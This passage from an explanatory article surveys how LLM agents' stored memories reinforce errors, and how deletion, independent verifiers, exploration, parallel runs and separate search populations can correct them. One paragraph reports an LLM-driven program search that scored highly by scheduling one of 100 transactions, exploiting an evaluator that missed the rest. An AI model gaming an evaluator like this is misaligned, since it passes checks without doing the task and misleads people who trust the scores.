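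Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to heat an egg and put it on a table. Warnings have an average reward of 0.65 from two uses among ten similar tasks, so they score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, more than any other option. The agent retrieves three failed runs and one successful one. In one failure, it tried to heat a tomato that it wasn't holding. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. A model call turns these runs into warnings, and the agent carries out the task with the warnings in its context. It then saves the new run and discards the warnings.

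The researchers compared this design with memories that store runs, rules or both. Each memory grew over ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the table gives success rates on new tasks afterwards.

| Model and task | Stored runs | Stored rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
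| Llama-4-Scout, science | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

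Anti-Persistence beat stored rules in all nine settings, averaging 59.9% against 49.0%. It came first in seven of the nine when compared with the older methods the researchers also tested. Both exceptions involved Gemma. On science tasks, storing runs and rules together did better, but by less than the usual variation between repeats. On household tasks, Reflexion, which keeps the agent's written reflections on its failures, did better, reaching 98.0%.

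Anti-Persistence also has a new way of choosing what to retrieve, so the table can't isolate the effect of discarding rules. A closer comparison used the same system and changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. Discarding the guidance raised success in all four settings. The gains were 28 points on household tasks and 12 on shopping for Llama-4-Scout, and 3 and 7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

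The design discards good rules along with bad ones, so the agent has to work out even reliable lessons again each time. Even so, it made slightly fewer model calls per task than when it stored only runs (about 9.3 compared with 9.5), partly because it sometimes read old runs directly and partly because some of its runs were shorter.

Keeping only the good rules had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for a memory that stored rules, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. When the researchers added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for this test, so the size of the fall may be unreliable.

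### Rules with a link to their source

Lee and colleagues keep the lessons and let the agent check them. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the original run and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts a task with all the lessons in its context. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or contradicts another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

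Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with only the lessons and 90.2 with the links. Agents with the links failed 4.5% of the tasks they usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for agents with only the lessons. Each task cost 17% more.

The links helped most when something had gone wrong. If an agent got stuck and opened an old run to find a particular fact, it scored 17 points higher than an agent with only the lessons. In a crafting game, one lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the method worked and completed the task.

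The links probably don't account for all of the 3.2-point gain. Agents with links also did better in runs where they opened none of them, and they reported using fewer lessons. The instruction to check lessons, which the comparison group didn't receive, may have made them more selective.

WikiTrace discards nothing, so the list of lessons in the context grows with the memory. A large memory would need a search step, which might miss the right lesson. A link lets the agent check the evidence behind a lesson but doesn't improve that evidence. The shop's agent could follow the link from its cache rule back to the run where it cleared the cache and saw a correct price. It might notice that it had tested only one product, but it wouldn't find the nightly job's log there.

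### Choosing what to store and delete

An agent can perform better when it keeps fewer of its records. When Xiong and colleagues checked runs against the right answer before storing them, the hospital agent was far more accurate than when it stored every run, even though it kept 1,012 records instead of 2,411. The researchers also delete records that gave poor results when reused and records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. Selective storage and deletion together improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything.

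Deleting rarely used records can remove the only record of an unusual fault, and it keeps a wrong record that the agent reads every day. Deleting records based on results avoids this problem if the results are accurate, but it can do harm when a language model judges the results, as the network-attack agent showed.

Even accurate results may remove a bad record too slowly. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that become outdated when facts change. In the ExpeL scheme, a new rule starts with a score of 2, gains a point for each vote in favour and loses one for each vote against, and the system deletes it at zero. Suppose each use produces one vote, and a change in the facts cuts a rule's accuracy from 95% to 75%. The rule still gains half a point per use on average. Its chance of ever losing one net point is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so a rule with a score of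 2 has a (1/3)², or about 11%, chance of ever reaching zero. Any points the rule gained before the change make that chance smaller.

Zhou and colleagues show that failures should count for more. The best ratio for detecting this change is

ln(0.25/0.05) / ln(0.95/0.75) ≈ 6.8,

or about seven successes to one failure. The system can keep a warning score that rises by 7 after a failure, falls by 1 after a success and never drops below zero. While the rule is 95% accurate, the score tends to fall by 0.6 per use. At 75%, it rises by 1 per use and soon reaches the threshold for deletion. A rule that is right 75% of the time may still be worth keeping, though, if the agent would do worse without it.

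Their full method also tests each new memory against fresh reasoning before the agent relies on it. In experiments with five open-weight models and questions whose underlying facts changed, vote-counting systems gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as this method. The advantage depends on having checked outcomes, which a model can't provide by grading its own answers.

### What deletion leaves behind

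A bad record can keep affecting an agent after it is removed, because the agent still has the runs that the record shaped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Anti-Persistence only reduces this problem, because temporary guidance shapes a run that the agent then keeps. Linking a record to its source run can make the problem worse if a bad rule shaped that run too, because the run will seem to confirm the rule. WikiTrace's tests avoided this risk because Lee and colleagues built the memory once, from runs in which the agent had no memory.

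An agent could record which rules it had in view during each run and, when it writes new rules, ignore the runs where it had any. That would break the cycle, but after a few months it might have to ignore nearly every run. Ignoring only the runs that followed bad rules would preserve more experience, but someone has to know which rules are bad.

Even perfect removal only returns the agent to what it knew before. Deleting the five unchecked endorsements of the cache note would correct the agent's overconfidence, but it would still consider the cache the most likely cause, and the nightly job would still be broken. Given the same log file, the same model may well write the same note again. To reach the right answer, it needs an observation that was never in its record, such as the nightly job's own log.

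## Adding independent evidence and exploration

The nightly job's log could correct the online shop's agent because the agent didn't write the log. A test result or a person's report could do the same. How much new evidence an agent needs depends on how strongly its old notes influence the next one, and urn models give a rough estimate.

### How much outside evidence is enough

Suppose an agent's memory grows one note at a time, and a share x of the notes is correct. A fraction v of new notes comes from a source that is always right, such as a script that compares the shop's prices with the supplier's list. The agent writes the rest under the influence of its memory. The next note is then correct with probability

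v + (1 − v) · f(x),

where f is the urn function for the agent's own notes. The numbers that follow illustrate the mathematics and don't come from measurements of a real agent.

Under linear reinforcement, f(x) = x, as in the Pólya urn. Let w = 1 − x be the wrong share. The next note is wrong with probability (1 − v)w, so in a memory of N notes the expected change in the wrong share is

[(1 − v)w − w] / (N + 1) = −vw / (N + 1).

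The wrong share always tends to fall as the memory grows, but only in proportion to N^(−v), where N is the number of notes. At v = 0.1, the memory must grow by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand, to halve the wrong share. A memory of 100 notes would have to grow to about 102,400.

Most of that delay comes from keeping every old note. If the memory instead stays at 100 notes and each new note replaces a random old one, the share of wrong notes is multiplied by 1 − v/100 each time and halves after about 690 new notes.

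Under quadratic reinforcement, where f(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), a small supply of correct notes may not be enough. The wrong share stays constant when

w = (1 − v) · w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Apart from w = 0, the solutions satisfy 2w² − (3 − v)w + 1 = 0, which has real roots only if (3 − v)² is at least 8. A mostly wrong memory can therefore sustain itself until v reaches 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. At v = 0.1, the tipping point is near 44% correct. Below it, the memory settles near 11% correct, and above it, the memory tends towards fully correct.

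Even above 17%, recovery can be extremely slow. The table shows how much a memory that starts with only wrong notes must grow before half its notes are correct, if it follows the average drift.

| Notes from the correct source | Linear reinforcement | Quadratic reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,024-fold | Never gets there |
| 20% | 32-fold | About 25,000-fold |
| 30% | 10-fold | About 33-fold |
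| 50% | 4-fold | About 5-fold |

A single large correction can also work. With v = 0.1 and 100 notes, of which 11 are correct, adding about 57 correct notes at once would move the memory past the tipping point. With 1,000 notes in the same proportions, it would take about 570, so correcting early takes far fewer notes.

Models of voting show a similar contrast. In *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009), some voters judge for themselves and others copy earlier voters in proportion to the votes so far. When at least half the voters are copiers, the result still converges, but more slowly than it would without them. In *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2011), the copiers always follow the majority instead. A wrong majority can then persist if fewer than half the voters are independent, even if the independent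 voters are always right. If they are right 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

Below the threshold, early luck matters a lot. By their formula, if 10% of voters are independent and always right, a vote that starts from zero still ends with a wrong majority 42% of the time. People seem to follow each other less rigidly. In *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011), about 50 people answered two-choice quiz questions in turn. As the share who could copy earlier answers approached 100%, convergence became extremely slow. With enough copiers, a simulation of a million voters using the copying rule measured in the experiment had two possible long-run outcomes.

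### Evidence with different errors

No real source is always right, so it matters which mistakes it makes. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a verifier (anything that checks stored records) must give scores that track the truth, and that its errors must not correlate with the errors already in the memory.

Their argument uses variance, which measures how widely the errors are spread. Let b be the error in a record's stored score and c the error in the verifier's score. Split the verifier's error into a part that follows the old error and an unrelated part, h:

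c = βb + h.

The system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's score. The remaining error is (1 − α)b + αc, and its variance is

(1 − α(1 − β))² · Var(b) + α² · Var(h).

If β is 1 or more, the first term can't fall below Var(b), so no correction of this kind reduces the variance.

A less accurate verifier can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are more independent of those in the stored scores. Let Var(b) = 1. Verifier A has independent errors (β = 0, Var(h) = 1) and is as noisy as the stored scores. Moving the stored scores halfway towards A's cuts the error variance to 0.5. Verifier B is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.74, but most of its error repeats the error in the stored scores (β = 0.8, Var(h) = 0.1). Even replacing every stored score with B's only cuts the variance to 0.74. A verifier with overlapping errors can therefore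 still help, but the overlap greatly reduces how much.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several verifiers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. They measured how well the stored scores correlated with the truth after each verifier had lowered the scores it considered too high.

| Verifier | Correlation of its errors with the old errors | Correlation of stored scores with truth after correction |
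|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Agreement among the first model's own repeated answers | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.05 | 0.81 |

To help much, a check needed to correlate with the truth as well as make errors independent of the old ones. Agreement among repeated answers was nearly uncorrelated with the old errors, but it was also nearly uncorrelated with the truth (0.10), so it helped little. The check against retrieved documents met both conditions.

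The questions probably made the contrast larger than usual. Of the 144 answers the first model had trusted, only 15 were correct. The GPT-5.4 models had to judge these obscure facts from what they learned in training, whereas the retrieval check could look them up. Its advantage may therefore come as much from access to the missing knowledge as from making different errors. The test also measured only the scores, not whether an agent would answer better with the corrected memory.

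Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

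9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more similar judges can't raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of statements. Some of these statements were ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a defensible reading. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%.

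### Asking the same model to check

A model that rechecks its own answer may have no new information, but it can fail even when it has all the information it needs. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues tried prompting models to recheck the total, but this helped little or only briefly. The original numbers were still in the context, so the obstacle was unreliable recalculation rather than missing evidence.

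The researchers also drew several answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and took the most common one. They matched the total amount of text to what the model would write if it reasoned step by step. This voting improved accuracy only slightly, far less than step-by-step reasoning did. One likely reason is that the answers at each turn continued the same transcript, so any mistake in it could affect them all.

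Tool results can fail as evidence too. After clearing the cache, the shop's agent saw the correct price on the real website, but that result fitted both theories equally well. Useful evidence has to be more likely under one explanation than the other.

### LUCID and the cost of a false alarm

LUCID, the correction that Asadolahi and colleagues tested on database queries, uses mechanical checks instead of another model's opinion. It marks a stored query as suspect in three situations:

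- The query fails, times out or gives different results when the software runs it twice.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It searches for a name that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another record.

LUCID then lowers the record's grade from right to wrong. It has no access to the correct answer, and it doesn't rewrite the query or call a model. The agent can still retrieve the record, but as an example of a failure.

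This repair raised accuracy on the BIRD questions from 54.0% to 56.9%. The gain was 1.9 points for one ordering of the questions and 3.9 for the other. Two orderings are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the comparison is fairly well controlled because the versions differed only in the stored grades.

LUCID misses most wrong records, because a query can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question. It can help anyway if enough of the records it marks are wrong. Let g be the average gain from marking down a wrong record and d the average damage from marking down a right one. Marking helps if the share of marked records that are wrong is above

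d / (g + d).

The threshold is 50% if the gain from marking a wrong record equals the damage from losing a right one, and 80% if the damage is four times the gain. About 90% of the records LUCID marked were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records, so marking would help unless the damage was more than nine times the gain.

In the memory of factual answers, the retrieval check marked down 123 trusted records and none of the 15 correct ones. Choosing 123 trusted records at random would include about 13 of those 15. Marking records down at random lowered the correlation between scores and truth by 0.16.

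### Trying what looks worse

Outside evidence can correct an agent's estimate of a record only if the agent tries that record. If the agent always reuses its best-scoring record, it may never learn that another is better. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with a right record and on 30% with a wrong one. It tries each record once and then always uses the one with the higher success rate. There is a 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% chance that the right record fails its first try and the wrong one succeeds. The right record's success rate is then 0, and the wrong record's can never fall that low, so the agent locks in to the wrong record even though every outcome it saw was accurate.

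Exploration means deliberately trying options that have scored poorly or have rarely been tried. If the agent picks a record at random on 10% of tasks, it tries the right one about five times in the next hundred tasks, which is usually enough to raise that record's score above 30%. Simsek's proof that a record's score approaches its true success rate similarly assumes that the chance of retrieving the record never falls below some fixed minimum.

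In his simulation, however, adding such a minimum made almost no difference. The correlation between scores and true usefulness stayed between 0.896 and 0.899 whether the system retrieved records at random on 0%, 5% or 10% of tasks. The search step already gave low-scoring records a reasonable chance of being retrieved, so the system explored without a special rule.

Agents can also aim their exploration at options they know little about. Wang and colleagues give a bonus to rarely tried ways of using past runs, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with each one. When the agent has only a small sample of similar tasks, the bonus can outweigh one bad result.

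### Independent runs

Running several separate attempts in parallel is another way to explore, because a mistake in one can't affect the others. *ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a small reasoning model recovers from a bad opening. The model was given the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own wrong solutions to competition maths problems and continued from there. The longer the wrong opening, the lower the final accuracy. Once a single long solution had stopped improving with more tokens, a majority vote over several separate solutions did better with the same total number of tokens.

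They then trained models to write separate lines of reasoning and combine them at the end. With eight lines, accuracy was 12.3% higher than with a single line for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. The gains over an ordinary majority vote were only 4.3% and 2.0%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the special training. Running the lines in parallel added about 7% to the waiting time but used far more computation.

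A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose each of the shop's agents has an 80% chance of blaming the cache and a 20% chance of finding the fault in the nightly job. Running ten agents raises the chance that at least one finds the fault to 89%, but a majority finds it only 0.6% of the time. Recognising the right diagnosis still requires independent evidence, such as a test that reproduces the stale prices, which could pick it out even if only one agent made it.

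Parallel runs can also be very similar to each other. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined 1,156 pairs of reasoning paths from a model trained to think in parallel. In 62% of pairs, the similarity score was at least 0.9. The training rewarded correct answers but not differences between paths, and the model mostly learned to write the same solution twice in different words.

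Full independence may also be unnecessary. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that first writes one solution, then branches only at points where the model was uncertain. On three benchmarks with three reasoning models, it performed about as well as fully parallel runs while using 7–30% fewer tokens. Later branching points often worked better than early ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the *ParaThinker* test, where bad openings did damage, because those openings all came from failed solutions. Many first attempts start well, and discarding a good start wastes work. However, a mistake made before the branching point appears in every branch.

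### Separate populations in program search

Some systems use language models to search for better programs, and they reuse outputs by design. The model proposes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the best programs go into the context for the next proposals. Developers often divide the search into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't influence every later proposal.

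The best number of separate searches varies widely. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 proposals for each combination. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, they worked out how best to divide about 800 proposals into separate runs. One method did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals and another with 36 runs of 22. On a data-transfer task, one method ranked last when judged by a single run but first when judged by the best of 40.

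Running a method more times also exposes more flaws in the evaluator. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one method scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Its program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, and the evaluator didn't check for the missing 99. Only two of the method's forty runs exploited this flaw so fully. Choosing the best of many runs therefore made the evaluator's error more likely to determine the result.

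Splitting a fixed budget among too many populations leaves each with too few steps to improve. In *FunFuzz* (2026), a system that generates programs to test compilers, a single population did well in 24 hours, while runs with 10 or 20 consistently did worse. *LLEMA* (2025), on a system that searches for new materials, reports that a moderate number of populations, such as five, best balanced trying new directions with refining good ones.

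Populations that exchange programs can lose their differences. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on a circle-packing problem, with 1,000 evaluations each. By the end, the populations that exchanged programs, called islands, had become alike, while populations with no contact stayed distinct. But exchange can also improve results. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), results improved steadily as the chance of combining programs from different islands rose from 0 to 50%. The researchers didn't test higher values, so the best level could be above 50%.

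A compromise is to share only when a population stops improving. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), an island gets ideas from another only after its own average improvement has stayed below a set threshold for five rounds. *AdaEvolve* (2026) has the model reflect and write new guidance when the search stalls. On both test problems, removing this step hurt results more than removing any other part of the design. The guidance gives the model a new direction, like the human instruction that got Lim and colleagues' agents to change strategy partway through a run.

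In these searches, an evaluator scores every program, which is an advantage the shop's agent lacks. Separate populations can preserve a good idea until a program that uses it scores well. Without a reliable evaluator, they may only preserve competing ideas, with no reliable way to tell which is better.

### When the early answer was right

Exploration lowers an agent's success rate when the agent already has the right answer. In the example with two records, an agent that always uses the right one succeeds on 60% of tasks. If it picks at random on 10% of tasks, it uses the wrong record on 5% of all tasks, and its success rate falls to 58.5%. Without exploration, at least 12% of agents would stay at 30%. Even if all the others always used the right record, the average would be at most 56.4%, so exploration improves the average over many tasks, though it might not over ten.

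Retrieval that favours variety involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the shop's memory holds 18 notes that blame the cache and two that blame the nightly job. A search that picks four notes at random misses both notes about the job 63% of the time. A search that always returns one note for each theory would never miss them. But if the agent then followed each theory half the time, the urn function would be flat at one half. With 10% of notes from an always-correct source, the correct share would settle at

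0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%,

whether the memory started out right or wrong. The rule would rescue a mostly wrong memory and ruin a mostly right one. Showing both theories is therefore useful only if the agent also weighs the evidence behind them.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many steps it takes and how many a mistake would waste. Suppose opening the nightly job's log takes one step and would reveal the fault, while pursuing the wrong theory wastes ten. Opening the log is worthwhile if the chance that the cache theory is wrong is above 10%. That chance is still 33% after a single log line that makes the cache twice as likely as the job to be the cause. A second run of 30 steps would take more steps than it could save. But suppose the agent is about to store its diagnosis, and a wrong note would waste ten steps in each of 20 later sessions, or 200 in total. A 30-step second run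 that reliably caught the mistake would then be worthwhile if the chance of error was above 15%.
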